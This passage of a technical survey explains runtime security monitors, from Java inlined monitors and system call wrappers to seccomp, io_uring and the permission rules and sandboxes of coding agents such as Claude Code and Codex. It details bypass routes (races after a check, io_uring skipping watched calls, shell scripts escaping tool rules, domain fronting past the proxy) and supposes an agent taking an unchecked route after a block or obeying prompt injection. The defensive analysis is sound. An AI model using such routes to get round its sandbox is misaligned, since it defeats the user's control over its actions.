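The 2010 inliner locks the monitor state before the check and unlocks it after the update, so no other thread can check or make a listed call in the meantime. This makes it secure for every policy, including those that are not race-free. In the chess game, thread 2 has to wait until thread 1's send has returned and the count has reached 100, even if the policy adds to the count after the send.

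The lock can also stop a program that obeys the policy, because some library methods make threads wait for one another. Dam and colleagues give the example of a barrier, a method m that blocks the first thread to call it until a second thread calls it too. In the original program, two threads call m and both continue. In the rewritten program, the first thread takes the lock, calls m and waits. The second thread needs the same lock to call m, so both threads wait forever, which is called a deadlock.

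The same could happen in more ordinary programs. If one thread waits to receive data that another thread in the program has to send over a connection, and the policy lists both the receive and send methods, the receiver would hold the lock that the sender needs.

Conservativity doesn't rule this out. A rewritten program that stops partway produces only traces that the original could also have produced up to that point. Dam and colleagues therefore define a stricter property, strong conservativity. A complete trace is one that can't continue, because the program has ended or all its threads are stuck, or one that goes on forever. Let T_c(P) be the set of complete traces of P, and let trunc_Π cut a trace off just before its first violation of Π, leaving it whole if there is none. The property is then:

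```
T_c(I(Π, P)) ⊆ trunc_Π(T_c(P))
```

This means that the monitor stops a program only if the program is about to break the policy. They prove that their inliner has this property if none of the listed methods can get stuck waiting, a condition that excludes the barrier.

Holding the lock also forces listed calls to run one at a time. Two ten-second downloads would finish in ten seconds if they ran in parallel, but would take twenty if the download method is on the list. Dam and colleagues suggest dividing the monitor state into independent parts, each with its own lock. In the chess game, the count of text messages and the count of bytes sent over the network could have separate locks, so a slow network send wouldn't delay a text message.

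### Releasing the lock before the call

The 2009 and 2014 papers chose the other design, which releases the lock before the call and takes it again afterwards. Erlingsson's original Java rewriter did the same. For the corrected message limit, with a refund for failed sends, the inserted code looks like this:

```
+ save the object and the arguments in fresh variables
+ lock(SecState)
+ if count < 100: count = count + 1
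+ else: exit the program
+ unlock(SecState)
  result = send(saved arguments)
+ lock(SecState)
+ if the send failed: count = count - 1
+ unlock(SecState)
+ pass on the result or the error
```

The class `SecState` holds the monitor state, and the program locks on the class itself. As in Vanoverberghe and Piessens's rewriter, the fresh variables ensure that the check and the call use the same arguments, though another thread can still change the contents of an array passed as an argument. The code then tries each of the policy's conditions in turn and applies the update for the first one that holds. If none holds, it ends the program.

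After the call, the code takes the lock again and applies the rule for a normal return or an error. Even if the rule changes nothing, the program receives the result or the error as it would without the monitor.

The Java virtual machine may raise an internal error at any time, for example if it runs out of memory while compiling a method. If such an error made a thread leave the inserted code partway through, the monitor's state could be wrong from then on. The 2010 inliner therefore catches every error raised in the inserted code and ends the program. This enforces the policy but may stop a program that hasn't violated it, so the proof of strong conservativity assumes a virtual machine that never raises internal errors.

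#### Why this is safe for race-free policies

With the lock released, the monitor records each call slightly before it happens and each return slightly after. When several threads are active, the order of the recorded trace can therefore differ from the real order.

But suppose the recorded trace has a return by one thread before a call by another. The events must have happened in this order:

```
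real return  →  recorded return  →  recorded call  →  real call
```

The real return therefore also came before the real call, so the real trace is a client-order preserving permutation of the recorded trace. The monitor has checked that the policy allows the recorded trace, and a race-free policy must then allow the real trace as well. Dam and colleagues prove that the inliner is secure, conservative and transparent for every race-free policy. Together with the theorem above, this means the race-free policies are exactly the ones that inserted code can enforce without blocking legitimate behaviour.

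This design also makes the rewritten program easier to certify. A proof about a multithreaded program normally has to cover every way its threads might interleave. Here, annotations in the program reduce the proof to checking each piece of inserted code as if it ran alone.

#### A limit on transparency

The 2010 paper contains a program that loses a legal trace whichever design the inliner uses. Here `before` and `after` are shared variables that start at 0, `r1` and `r2` belong to thread 2, and no lock protects any of them:

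```
thread 1             thread 2
before = 1           r1 = after
send()               send()
after = 1            r2 = before
                     if r1 == 1 and r2 == 0: send()
```

If `send` does very little, the program can send a third message, even though thread 1's code sets `before` to 1 and only then sets `after` to 1. Java allows compilers and processors to reorder accesses to shared variables that no lock protects, because this makes programs faster. Thread 2 can therefore legally end up with `r1` = 1 and `r2` = 0, which leads to the third send.

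Locks around each send stop the compiler from moving the variable accesses past the send, so the rewritten program can't send the third message, even if the policy would allow it. Dam and colleagues conclude that transparency is only really meaningful for programs that synchronise their access to shared variables. This limitation matters little in practice, since few programmers would want a program to depend on such reordering.

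#### Tools that overlook the gap

General monitoring tools for Java often ignore the delay between an operation and its report to the monitor. According to *Sound Concurrent Traces for Online Monitoring Technical Report* (Soueidi and Falcone, 2024), JavaMOP and similar tools put a lock around the monitor but not around the operation. The paper gives the example of a rule that a program may grant a resource only after a request. If thread 1 makes the request but pauses before reporting it, thread 2 can grant the resource and report the grant first. The monitor then wrongly reports a violation.

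Extending the lock to cover the operation prevents this, but it also makes the operations run one at a time and hides whether they were originally concurrent. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) states the general requirement that a monitor must account for every order of events that the program's concurrency permits. Soueidi and Falcone's tool, FACTS, records only the orderings that the program's own synchronisation guarantees and leaves other events unordered. It warns when the rule depends on an ordering that is missing. FACTS can run without making the program wait if the user accepts a short delay in the verdict. This is useful for finding bugs, but the verdict comes too late to stop a message.

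### Four applications and what the monitor cost them

Dam and colleagues tested the 2010 inliner, which holds the lock, on four Java applications for phones:

| Application | Policy | Listed calls | Original size | Growth | Rewriting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageExchange, which swaps pictures over Bluetooth | Send only the file that the user approved last | 2 | 35.2 KB | 1.1% | 0.56 s |
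| Snake, a game that uploads scores | Send nothing over the network after reading phone memory | 2 | 23.2 KB | 1.1% | 0.48 s |
| MobileJam, a traffic reporter | Connect only to one Yahoo service | 4 | 196.2 KB | 0.2% | 1.80 s |
| BatallaNaval, a battleship game played by text message | Send at most a fixed number of messages | 2 | 81.8 KB | 0.3% | 1.25 s |

They rewrote the applications on an ordinary computer and report that the inliner enforced all four policies. Because these were normal applications, the result shows that the policies work with real software, but not that the monitor withstands a program written to exploit races.

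In a test on a Sony Ericsson W810i phone, a loop that called an empty method a million times took 407 milliseconds before rewriting and 1,358 afterwards, so the rewriting added about 951 nanoseconds per call. The loop took more than three times as long because the method itself did nothing. For a game that sends 100 messages, the added time would be about a tenth of a millisecond.

They point out that this test doesn't measure the time lost when listed calls have to take turns, which depends heavily on the application. Releasing the lock avoids most of that loss but requires taking it twice per call, so the overhead per call is probably a little higher.

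### Are the other policies mistakes?

The theorem would matter little in practice if every policy that is not race-free were a mistake by its writer. The message limit looks like such a mistake. Counting after the send allows more messages than the writer intended, and counting before it fixes this with almost no downside. The policy about m and n is similar, since a program that needs m's work done before n starts should wait for m to return.

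The results for the four phone applications are more mixed. MobileJam's policy is race-free because the monitor checks only the address of each connection. BatallaNaval's is race-free if the monitor counts each send before it happens. ImageExchange's is not race-free, assuming the monitor records an approval when the approval dialog returns. One thread may start to send picture A just before the dialog in another thread returns with approval for picture B. If the dialog returns first instead, A is no longer the last approved file and the send breaks the policy. A policy that allowed the program to send any file the user had ever approved would be race-free but looser than the original.

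Snake's policy is the file-then-send rule, which isn't race-free either. Let r be the private read and s a send by another thread. The policy allows s↑ r↑ and forbids r↑ s↑, but the program can't guarantee the order of these two calls. To be race-free, the policy must also forbid private reads while a send is in progress. Any earlier send must then return before a private read starts, and client-order preserving permutations keep that order.

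The stricter rule would stop a game that loads saved scores from a file in one thread while another uploads a score, even though the upload contains nothing from the file. Under the looser rule, releasing the lock often does no harm. Suppose thread 2 passes its check and pauses, thread 1 reads the private file, and thread 2 then sends. This trace breaks the rule, but thread 2 chose its message before the private text reached the program. The text can leave this way only if another thread can still change the message's contents, for example because the message is in a shared array.

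A policy that is not race-free is probably a mistake if it sets a limit or requires one step before another. Rules that withdraw a permission are different, because a withdrawal can always overlap with an operation that another thread has just started. The writer of such a rule must either stop some harmless programs or accept that a few operations will go ahead while the rule takes effect, and neither choice is necessarily a mistake.

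A monitor that makes threads wait instead of ending the program would make this choice easier. *EnforceMOP* (Luo and Rosu, 2013) describes a system for multithreaded Java programs that blocks threads whose next action would break a rule. Under the stricter version of Snake's policy, such a monitor would delay loading the saved scores until the upload had finished. Waiting doesn't help a thread that tries to send after a private read, because the rule never allows sending after that. The monitor would then have to end the program or return an error.

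### What a monitor inside the virtual machine could still do

The theorem applies only to code inserted around a call. Inserted code has to finish before the call begins, so there is always a moment when the record has changed and the call hasn't started. The virtual machine carries out the call itself, so a monitor built into it could check the policy, update the record and start the call as a single step that no other thread can interrupt. Such a monitor could enforce the rule about m and n exactly, without making thread 2 wait for m to return.

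A callee-site check, placed at the entry of m, comes close to this. The record changes only after thread 1 has entered m, so thread 2 can't act on it too early. Either approach requires a modified virtual machine or library, which inlining was meant to avoid.

Exact enforcement doesn't fix a badly written policy. If the policy counts messages after each send and so allows 101 of them, a monitor in the virtual machine would allow 101 too.

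*Enforcing Authorization Policies using Transactional Memory Introspection* (Birgisson, Dhawan and colleagues, 2008) describes a reference monitor built on software transactional memory. In this kind of system, a thread runs a block of code provisionally. The system then makes all the block's changes visible to other threads at once, or discards them and reruns the block if another thread has interfered. The security check is part of this process, so no other thread can change the relevant data between the check and the effect. In a talk at the mathematics institute IPAM, a member of the team reported an acceptable slowdown on four substantial servers. The approach works best for changes to the program's own memory, which the system can undo. It can't undo sending a text message, so the monitor would have to delay each send until it had decided whether to allow it.

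## System call monitors: arguments that change and requests that skip the watched calls

A monitor inside the Java virtual machine covers only the programs that run there. But a program in any language needs the operating system's kernel to reach a file or a network, because the processor lets only the kernel control the disk and network hardware. The program makes its request through a system call. It puts a number that identifies the operation and a few arguments into registers, the small storage slots inside the processor, and runs a special instruction that switches to the kernel, which does the work and returns the result. An app's Java code, its native libraries and any shell it starts all use the same few hundred system calls, so the system call boundary is an obvious place for a monitor.

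### A wrapper around the call

A system call wrapper is code that intercepts calls on their way into the kernel. It can examine a call's arguments, refuse the call or record it. With a wrapper, the file-then-send rule needs no rewriter:

```
  program                          wrapper, inside the kernel

  open private file   ------->     privateRead = true
                                   pass the call on

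  send report         ------->     if privateRead: refuse
                                   otherwise pass the call on
```

The flag is now in the kernel's memory, where the program can't change it. The wrapper also runs for reflective calls, native code and classes downloaded at run time, since they all need the kernel to open a file.

Wrappers are also easy to install. *Linux Security Modules* (Wright et al., 2002) points out that a loadable module can replace entries in the table that the Linux kernel uses to find its system calls, without changing the kernel's source code. *A Decade of OS Access-Control Extensibility* (Watson, 2013) reports that antivirus products widely used this technique.

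A wrapper falls short of the reference monitor that Anderson described because it runs before the kernel has read the whole request. It does resemble one in that the program can't tamper with it, it runs on every call, and it can be short enough to verify.

### Two reads of one argument

A file name is too long for a register. The program therefore leaves the name in its own memory and passes a pointer, the address where the name starts. The wrapper follows the pointer and reads the name to make its decision. If it lets the call through, the kernel follows the same pointer and reads the name again:

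```
  program's memory:          file name
                             /       \
                   first read         second read
                   wrapper decides    kernel opens the file
```

Other threads in the program can change the file name in memory after the wrapper checks it, so the kernel may open a file that the wrapper never approved. This is called a time-of-check to time-of-use race. A lock like the one that kept the chess game's message count accurate wouldn't help, since the program's threads can write to their own memory without taking the wrapper's lock. Even if the name stays the same, the wrapper and the kernel each work out which file it refers to, and a folder or link can change in between.

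Some developers regarded these races as a theoretical worry until 2007, when Robert Watson of the University of Cambridge examined the 23 wrappers that one toolkit offered for UNIX systems. Sixteen had at least one such flaw. Some flaws defeated an access rule, while others produced false log entries. Three of the other seven wrappers used only the system call number or the identity that the kernel keeps for each process, so they never read anything the program could change.

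Watson also reviewed attempts to fix the design. One made the memory holding the arguments read-only during a call, but memory protection works on whole blocks, so a thread that needed to write unrelated data in the same block would fail. Another gave the wrapper and the kernel a single shared copy of each argument. This stopped the argument from changing but slowed the system significantly, and the kernel could still interpret the argument differently from the wrapper.

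### Checking the kernel's own copy

Wright and colleagues considered the system call boundary for Linux Security Modules (LSM), a framework that lets developers add access rules to Linux, and rejected it. A check there is open to races, may repeat work that the kernel does anyway, and may lack information that the decision needs. They placed hooks, points where the kernel calls a security module, just ahead of each access to one of the kernel's internal objects. When a program opens a file, the steps run in this order:

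1. The kernel copies the file name out of the program's memory.
2. It finds the file and builds an internal record of it.
3. The hook gives the security module that record and the identity of the process.
4. The module allows the access or returns an error.
5. If the module allows it, the kernel opens the file that the record describes.

Changing the name after the first step has no effect, because the kernel doesn't read it again. The module can also identify the file the program will get, whatever name the program used.

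A module can attach its own data to the kernel's objects, so it could store `privateRead` in its record of the process. The framework leaves it to the module to lock that record, so the races that the Java inliners had to solve can still occur there.

This repair requires developers to change the kernel itself. They must put a hook everywhere the kernel touches a controlled object, and any place they miss becomes an unmediated channel. To limit the number of hooks, Wright and colleagues made them mostly restrictive. A module can refuse an access that the kernel was about to grant, but when the kernel refuses a request itself, it often returns without consulting the module, so the module can't keep a complete log of failed attempts.

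FreeBSD, another open-source operating system, has a similar framework called the MAC (Mandatory Access Control) Framework, whose development Watson led. In Watson's example of a file write, the kernel locks its record of the file, calls each loaded policy that handles writes, writes the data if none of them denies the write, and then releases the lock. The lock prevents other threads from changing the file's security label between the check and the write.

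Each policy receives the identities of both the process that opened the file and the process now writing to it. A policy can therefore withdraw access to a file that is already open, whereas in Boxify most operations no longer went through the monitor, called the Broker, once it had handed over an open file or connection. FreeBSD also includes the LOMAC policy, which lowers a process's integrity label when the process reads less trustworthy data. This is much like setting `privateRead`, except that it protects the system from bad input rather than preventing secrets from leaking.

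The framework does not pass policies the data a program is writing, because that data is still in the program's memory and could change after the check. As a result, a policy can't scan a write for a phone number, for example, but policy writers also can't mistakenly rely on a check of data that may later change.

Watson describes a trade-off in choosing the roughly 250 entry points through which the framework and its policies communicate. Finer-grained checks allow more expressive rules but make the policies more complex. Fewer places that call the framework make it easier to validate, but too few leave something unprotected. FreeBSD first shipped the framework in 2003 as an experiment and put it in the default kernel in 2009. Apple built the app sandboxes of OS X and iOS on it, and Juniper's router software uses it to control which programs can run, based on digital signatures.

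### Checking only values that can't change

Linux also has a monitor at the system call boundary. A process can install a seccomp ("secure computing") filter, a small program that the kernel runs on every later system call. The filter receives the call's number, the arguments in the registers and a few other facts about the call. *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, in the Linux kernel documentation, explains that the filter can't follow a pointer into the program's memory. The kernel already holds every value the filter examines, so no other thread can change those values between the check and the call.

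Like the sound wrappers in Watson's study, a seccomp filter is safe because it doesn't read the program's memory. It can stop a program from creating network connections, but it can't tell which file the program wants to open or which server it wants to contact, because the name and address are in memory. It also keeps no record from one call to the next, so it can't enforce the file-then-send rule. A well-behaved program could install a stricter filter after reading a private file, since the kernel runs every installed filter and applies the strictest result, but an untrusted program could skip this step.

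Unlike most inlined monitors, a filter passes to every child process, so a shell that an app starts has the same limits. The filter still has to check the convention for numbering system calls as well as the call number, because some processors accept several conventions and the same number may stand for different operations in each.

The developers write that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox". It is meant to reduce the amount of kernel code a program can reach, and therefore the number of kernel bugs it can exploit. For rules about what a program may do with information, they recommend other defences, potentially including a Linux Security Module (LSM).

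Container software uses seccomp in this way. Docker, which runs applications in isolated containers, applies a default filter that disables around 44 system calls. Landlock, a Linux security module that lets a program restrict its own access to files and other resources, uses the LSM hooks. The sandboxes that confine coding agents on Linux and macOS build on these mechanisms.

### Asking another process to decide

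Since 2019, a seccomp filter has been able to refer a system call to a second process, called the supervisor. The kernel suspends the call and notifies the supervisor, which can read the program's memory and so can find out which file the program named. It may then answer in one of two ways:

- It can perform the operation itself and give the program the result.
- It can tell the kernel to carry on with the original call.

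The second answer, letting the kernel run the call, reopens the gap because the kernel reads the file name from the program's memory again after the supervisor has read it. The Linux manual page *seccomp_unotify(2)* warns that another part of the program could rewrite the arguments while the call is waiting, and concludes that the mechanism "can not be used to implement a security policy!"

They designed it instead to let a more privileged supervisor do things that a process lacks the privilege to do itself, such as attaching a file system in a container. If the process asks for something that it could do with its own privileges, the supervisor can safely let the call continue, because the kernel's ordinary checks will stop the call if the arguments have changed to something forbidden.

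The supervisor can avoid the second read by performing the operation itself. It copies the file name once, uses that copy both to make its decision and to open the file, and hands the open file to the program. Boxify's Broker works on the same principle. The kernel documentation also advises a supervisor to copy all the arguments into its own memory before making any decision, but this helps only if the supervisor then acts on its copy instead of letting the kernel continue the call.

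Even then, a signal can interrupt the program while it waits. The program may then abandon the call and reuse the memory, so the supervisor would read meaningless bytes. The maintainers therefore say that a supervisor should check that the call is still waiting after every read and before using the data. They also warn that a program may be able to bypass the supervisor if the existing filters let it install its own filters.

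A newer option restarts calls that a signal interrupts before the supervisor has received them. This makes the notification mechanism more convenient but does not make it a security monitor. According to the documentation, the option does not prevent the race, and the supervisor must authorise a restarted call from scratch because the program may have changed the memory in the meantime.

### io_uring: a queue beside the gate

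All of these monitors except the LSM and MAC hooks rely on each operation arriving as its own system call. Since 2019, Linux has offered an alternative interface called io_uring. *io_uring*, a proposal for restricting the interface (Garzarella, 2020), describes it as a way to perform input and output without waiting for each operation. The program and the kernel share memory that holds two queues. The program writes requests to the submission queue, and the kernel carries them out and writes the results to the completion queue.

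With io_uring, one system call can start many operations, which is much faster for a busy server. The requests can open files, read them, create network connections and send data. *Task-level io_uring restrictions* (2026), an article on the Linux development news site LWN, calls io_uring "an independent system-call API" for all practical purposes.

Suppose the file-then-send program uses io_uring for both steps. It makes a system call to set up the queues and perhaps others to tell the kernel that requests are waiting, but none of these calls specifies the file or the server. A wrapper around the ordinary calls for opening files and sending data never runs, so `privateRead` stays false and the program sends the report. The program avoids the check without changing any argument or tampering with any record, which makes io_uring an unmediated channel for any monitor that watches individual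 calls.

#### Monitors that watch

Some security products only observe system calls and raise an alarm when activity looks suspicious. In April 2025 the security company ARMO demonstrated that several such products missed activity carried out through io_uring. InfoQ (2025) reported that Falco, a widely used open-source monitor, was completely ineffective against this activity because it relied on intercepting system calls. Microsoft Defender for Endpoint on Linux missed access to sensitive files, the installation of malware and cryptocurrency mining.

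Defender's file integrity monitor still detected changes to files. ARMO says the monitor probably relies on a kernel feature that reports file changes however a program requests them. Microsoft had not publicly confirmed this, according to trackr.live's *io_uring Reads Your Files and Opens Sockets Without Calling the Syscalls*. The article also says that another monitor, Tetragon, could detect the activity only if its users had already written rules for the io_uring paths, which few would have done.

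Sysdig, a company that sells products based on Falco, responded with a rule that detects when a program sets up io_uring. The rule is a quick fix, since a program normally has to make the setup call before it can queue any requests, but it doesn't detect what the program then does with io_uring. That may be enough on a machine where no legitimate software uses the interface, but the alert would be nearly worthless on a database server that uses it constantly.

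InfoQ reported that Falco's maintainers had acknowledged the gap and were working in 2025 on plugins based on LSM hooks. This is the more thorough fix, because a hook in front of the file object runs however the request reached the kernel. But it requires developers to rebuild the monitor around a different source of events.

#### Filters that block

Jens Axboe, who maintains io_uring, explained in *Per-task io_uring opcode restrictions* (Axboe, 2026) that seccomp works well for ordinary system calls because the call number and arguments contain what the filter needs. With io_uring, that information is in the queue, so sandboxing software such as Docker could do little except disable the interface entirely.

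Docker had already done so, though for a different reason. Its developers removed the io_uring calls from the default filter's permitted list because attackers could use flaws in io_uring to break out of containers, as dvdksn (2026) explains in *docs*, a proposed addition to Docker's documentation. The decision also affected legitimate software. *io_uring is blocked by the default seccomp profile*, a bug report about Docker 25, objected that the filter blocked io_uring but allowed an older interface for the same kind of work.

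Lix, a tool for building software packages, blocks io_uring in its build sandbox for the reason Axboe gives. Lix's *Block io_uring in the Linux sandbox* adds that the kernel routinely gains new io_uring operations, so a sandbox that was complete when it was written might not stay complete. Programs in the sandbox get the same error as on a kernel without io_uring, and those that can fall back on ordinary system calls will still work.

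In February 2026 Axboe submitted a more precise fix, described in *io_uring cBPF filter support* (Axboe, 2026). The kernel could already enable or disable whole types of io_uring operation, but only for one set of queues at a time. The new code attaches a small filter program to each type of operation, and the filter can examine some of a request's details. Leemhuis, a kernel developer, reported that the change went into Linux 7.0.

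The filters run after the kernel has copied a request's details into its own memory, so, like the LSM hooks, they check values that the program can no longer change. This includes settings that the program passes in memory, which a seccomp filter can't read. The manual page *io_uring_register_bpf_filter(3)* from liburing, the library that programs use to work with io_uring, lists what the filters receive. For a new network socket, they receive the type of network and the protocol. For opening a file, they receive the mode and various options, such as whether the file name may lead outside a given folder.

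The list contains neither the file's name nor the address of a server. A sandbox can use the filters to forbid all network sockets or allow only certain kinds, but not to keep a program away from one private file. For that it still needs a Linux security module or a restricted view of the file system.

The filters do solve the problem of new operations that troubled Lix's developers. One option makes the kernel deny every type of operation that has no filter, so operations added in later kernels start out blocked. A process's children inherit its filters and can add to them but never loosen them. Queues created before the process installed its filter remain unrestricted, so whoever starts an untrusted program has to install the filter first and make sure the program doesn't receive any older queues.

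#### A dispute about Landlock

In principle, a monitor based on LSM hooks shouldn't need a special fix for io_uring. But in June 2026, a report on the kernel's security mailing list claimed that a program could use io_uring to avoid Landlock's limits on the commands that programs can send to devices. Axboe agreed that any fix belonged in Landlock and suggested that its developers look at the existing io_uring hooks for SELinux, an older security module.

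Landlock's maintainer replied in *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) that Landlock had no io_uring hooks because it didn't need them. The queues a sandboxed program sets up inherit its restrictions, so it can't use them to gain new access. It could get wider access only if an unsandboxed process handed over its own queues. Landlock treats that like handing over an open file, which is outside its purpose because the other process chose to share something it had the right to use.

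Salaün's argument about inherited restrictions is convincing for queues that the sandboxed program creates itself. It means a process can even build a restricted set of queues and pass it to others, knowing that they can't use it to reach anything beyond the Landlock policy. However, Salaün's reply doesn't cover the device commands that prompted the report, and an inherited restriction has no effect if the code that carries out an operation never checks it. Salaün mentions an open request to add io_uring tests to Landlock, which would be the direct way to find out whether device commands are checked.

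## Coding agents: rules on tools and the shell beside them

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to write and run software on a developer's computer. Two widely used examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The kernel checks behind an agent's sandbox apply only once a command is running. The agent's own software makes an earlier check, based on the names of tools.

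### From the model's text to an action

A language model produces only text, so the agent's software has to carry out whatever the model chooses. Each step goes like this:

1. The software sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, such as one that reads a file and one that runs a shell command.
2. The model replies with the name of a tool and its arguments, for example the file reader and a path.
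3. The tool layer, the part of the software that receives these calls, compares the call with the user's rules.
4. If the rules permit the call, the software runs the tool and sends the result back to the model, which then chooses its next call.

Anthropic documents three kinds of rule for Claude Code. An allow rule lets a tool call run without asking the user, an ask rule prompts the user, and a deny rule blocks the call. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches, so a narrow allow rule can't make an exception to a broad deny rule.

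If no rule matches, the outcome depends on the permission mode. Manual mode prompts the user before file edits and most shell commands that change something. In auto mode a second model reviews the action instead. Bypass mode skips the prompts, and Anthropic recommends it only inside a container or virtual machine where the agent can't do damage.

Claude Code enforces these rules in its own code. Instructions in the user's prompt, or in the notes file that Claude Code loads with a project, affect what the model attempts but not what the software permits. Users can also add hooks, which are their own programs that Claude Code runs before a tool call and that can block the call.

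### How far this resembles an inlined monitor

The check on a tool works much like a callee-site check. It runs just before a named operation, in the same process as the code that performs it, and has access to the real arguments. It applies to every call to that tool, whatever text led the model to make the call. The model can't skip the check, because the model's output is only data for the tool layer. Erlingsson and Schneider had to guard every jump and memory write in an x86 program to get the same assurance.

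The similarity to inlined monitors ends at the shell tool. An ordinary tool call names one operation, but a shell call carries a whole program as its argument, and nobody has inserted checks into that program. Magazinius and colleagues handled a similar case in JavaScript by passing each string through a function that inserted checks before the program evaluated the string. A coding agent's tool layer inspects the string, decides whether to allow it, and if so hands it to the shell unchanged. After that, the tool rules no longer apply to what the shell does.

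The designers of inlined monitors assumed that a program's author might want to defeat the monitor. But a model may take an unchecked route simply because the checked one returned an error and the task is unfinished, much as a developer would try another command. Or it may follow hostile instructions hidden in a web page or file it reads, an attack called prompt injection. A rule has to hold in both cases, so it's safer to identify which routes reach the file than to infer the model's intent.

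### One file rule in Claude Code

Suppose a project's owner writes a rule that denies reading a private file in the project. The rule blocks Claude Code's built-in tools for reading, editing and writing that file, but the tool for editing notebooks needs its own rule. Anthropic describes the rule's coverage of other built-in tools that read files, such as the search tools, as a best effort.

Claude Code follows symbolic links, which are file names that point to other files. A deny rule applies if either the requested path or the file it points to matches, while an allow rule applies only if both do. When a tool opens the file, it confirms that the path still leads to the approved location. This guards against the kind of race that Watson found in system call wrappers.

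The wording of a rule also matters. Claude Code checks file access only against rules for reading and editing. It accepts a rule that denies the search tool access to a particular folder, but never applies it to searches.

Shell commands are harder to cover. The read rule extends to file commands that Claude Code recognises, such as the standard ones for printing a file or its first few lines. It also covers files that a command redirects its input from, and edit rules cover files that it redirects its output to. But Anthropic says the rules miss commands that read the file without naming it, such as a search through the whole folder, and programs that open files themselves, such as a Python script, where the file's name may not appear in the command. Java rewriters had the same problem with native code.

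#### What the sandbox adds

To cover those cases, Claude Code can run shell commands in a sandbox. It uses Seatbelt, which is built into macOS, or bubblewrap on Linux, where it can also add a seccomp filter that blocks local sockets. The limits apply to the command and every process it starts, and to commands that subagents run. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, Claude Code merges the paths in its file rules into the sandbox's own lists. The rule on the private file therefore also applies to the Python script, and the operating system refuses to open the file for it.

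Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and on Windows it runs only inside a Linux subsystem. When it is on, commands can write only to the working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user has added. They can still read almost everything on the computer, including files that hold passwords and keys, unless the user denies those paths. If the sandbox can't start, perhaps because a package is missing, Claude Code by default runs the commands without it. A setting makes it exit instead, which is safer for anyone relying on the sandbox for security.

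The sandbox also blocks commands from writing to the files from which Claude Code loads its settings and hooks, since a command that could edit them might grant itself permissions or add a hook that runs with no limits. An inlined monitor has the same problem with `privateRead`. Users can't exempt individual files from this protection and can remove it only by turning off all of the sandbox's limits on files.

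#### What the sandbox leaves out

The sandbox covers shell commands and their child processes, and Anthropic lists a good deal that runs outside it:

- The built-in file and web tools run inside the Claude Code process and follow only the permission rules.
- Hooks and local tool servers, which are separate programs that give the agent extra tools, run with the user's full access.
- Commands that the user has excluded run unconfined, often because they don't work in a sandbox.
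- Apps that the agent operates through the screen run on the user's real desktop.

Because of the first exclusion, permission rules and sandbox settings don't cover the same tools. A read rule for a path also applies in the sandbox, but the built-in file reader can still open a path that the user denies only in the sandbox settings. Similarly, the sandbox's list of allowed domains doesn't limit the built-in web fetch tool. A careful user therefore writes the restriction as a permission rule and also turns on the sandbox.

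If a user excludes a script in the project folder from the sandbox, the agent can edit the script and then run it with the user's full access. When a command fails in the sandbox, the model may ask to rerun it outside, and in Manual mode the user has to approve. However, an allow rule that matches the command also approves the rerun, so a rule added to avoid a prompt can let the command out of the sandbox. A stricter setting disables these reruns, but then some commands that fail only because of the sandbox won't run unless the user excludes them.

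The table follows the private file through these routes:

| Route to the private file | Read rule alone | Read rule with the sandbox on |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in file reader | Rule blocks it | Rule blocks it |
| Shell command that names the file in a form Claude Code recognises | Rule blocks it | Rule and operating system both block it |
| Shell command that reads the file without naming it | No check on the file | Operating system blocks it |
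| Script that opens the file itself | No check on the file | Operating system blocks it |
| Excluded command, or a retry outside the sandbox | Rule blocks it only if the text names the file recognisably | Same as without the sandbox |
| Hook or local tool server | No check on the file | No check on the file |

For the last two rows, Anthropic's remedy is to run the whole Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or a separate sandbox. One boundary then covers the tools, the servers and the shell. This takes more work to set up than a rule, and everything Claude Code legitimately needs has to be available inside the boundary.

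#### The network proxy

A sandboxed command reaches the network through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays traffic. On Linux the command has no network connection of its own, and on macOS the sandbox by default blocks every connection except the one to the proxy. The proxy checks the name of each requested server against the user's lists of allowed and denied domains. The allowed list starts empty, so in Manual mode the first connection to a new server produces a prompt.

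Programs that ignore the proxy, including most database drivers, can't connect at all, even to an allowed server. The user may have to exclude a legitimate program from the sandbox to make it work. Boxify made the same choice on Android. If an app used a function that Boxify's designers had missed, the app failed instead of getting around the monitor.

Anthropic acknowledges a weakness in the proxy, which relies on the server name that the program supplies and by default doesn't decrypt the connection to check where the request is going. A program might give an allowed name and reach a different server on the same hosting service, a technique called domain fronting. If the user allows a broad domain such as GitHub, where anyone can open an account, a program may also be able to send data out through that site without bypassing the proxy. Anthropic suggests that users who need more protection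 install their own proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic. It notes elsewhere that sandboxed processes share the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw could in theory let a process escape the sandbox.

The proxy can also hide secrets from the commands that use them. If the user marks a password or access token as masked, commands receive a placeholder, and the proxy swaps in the real value when a request goes to an approved server. AppGuard did much the same with phone numbers, but it made the swap inside the app's own process, while Claude Code makes it outside the sandbox. Claude Code's masking depends on an experimental setting that lets the proxy decrypt traffic, and on macOS Claude Code blocks masked files altogether.

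None of this directly enforces the file-then-send rule, because the permission rules and sandbox settings apply to one action at a time and keep no flag like `privateRead`. A user could write a hook that keeps one, but it would have to recognise every private read, including those inside scripts. The usual substitute is to block access to the private file or the outside servers for the whole session. Anthropic advises limiting both file and network access, because a compromised agent with open network access could send out any key it could read, and one with open file access could alter the system to regain network access.

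### Codex: what the agent can do and when it must ask

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* divides the controls in Codex into two layers. The sandbox mode sets what Codex can technically do when it runs a command, and the approval policy sets when it has to stop and ask. OpenAI defines three common settings for each:

| Sandbox mode | What Codex can do | Approval policy | When Codex asks |
|---|---|---|---|
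| read-only | Inspect files | untrusted | Before any command outside a trusted set |
| workspace-write | Also edit files in the project and run routine commands there | on-request | When it needs to go beyond the sandbox |
| danger-full-access | Anything the user can do | never | Never |

The user chooses separately what the agent can do and when it must ask for approval. An agent that works overnight can run with workspace-write and never ask, so it can finish without anyone at the keyboard but stays inside the project. Turning off approvals doesn't give the agent full access unless the user selects that too.

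Local Codex sessions use the operating system's sandbox by default, with no network access and with writes usually limited to the project. Claude Code always has rules and prompts, but the user must turn on its sandbox. If a check misjudges a command, the sandbox still limits the damage in Codex's default setup, but Claude Code may be running without one.

Codex has its own gap with connectors, which link the agent to outside services such as email. Their effects happen on someone else's computer, where a local sandbox can't limit them. OpenAI states that Codex can ask for approval when the description of a connector's tool lists side effects, so this check depends on the tool's own description.

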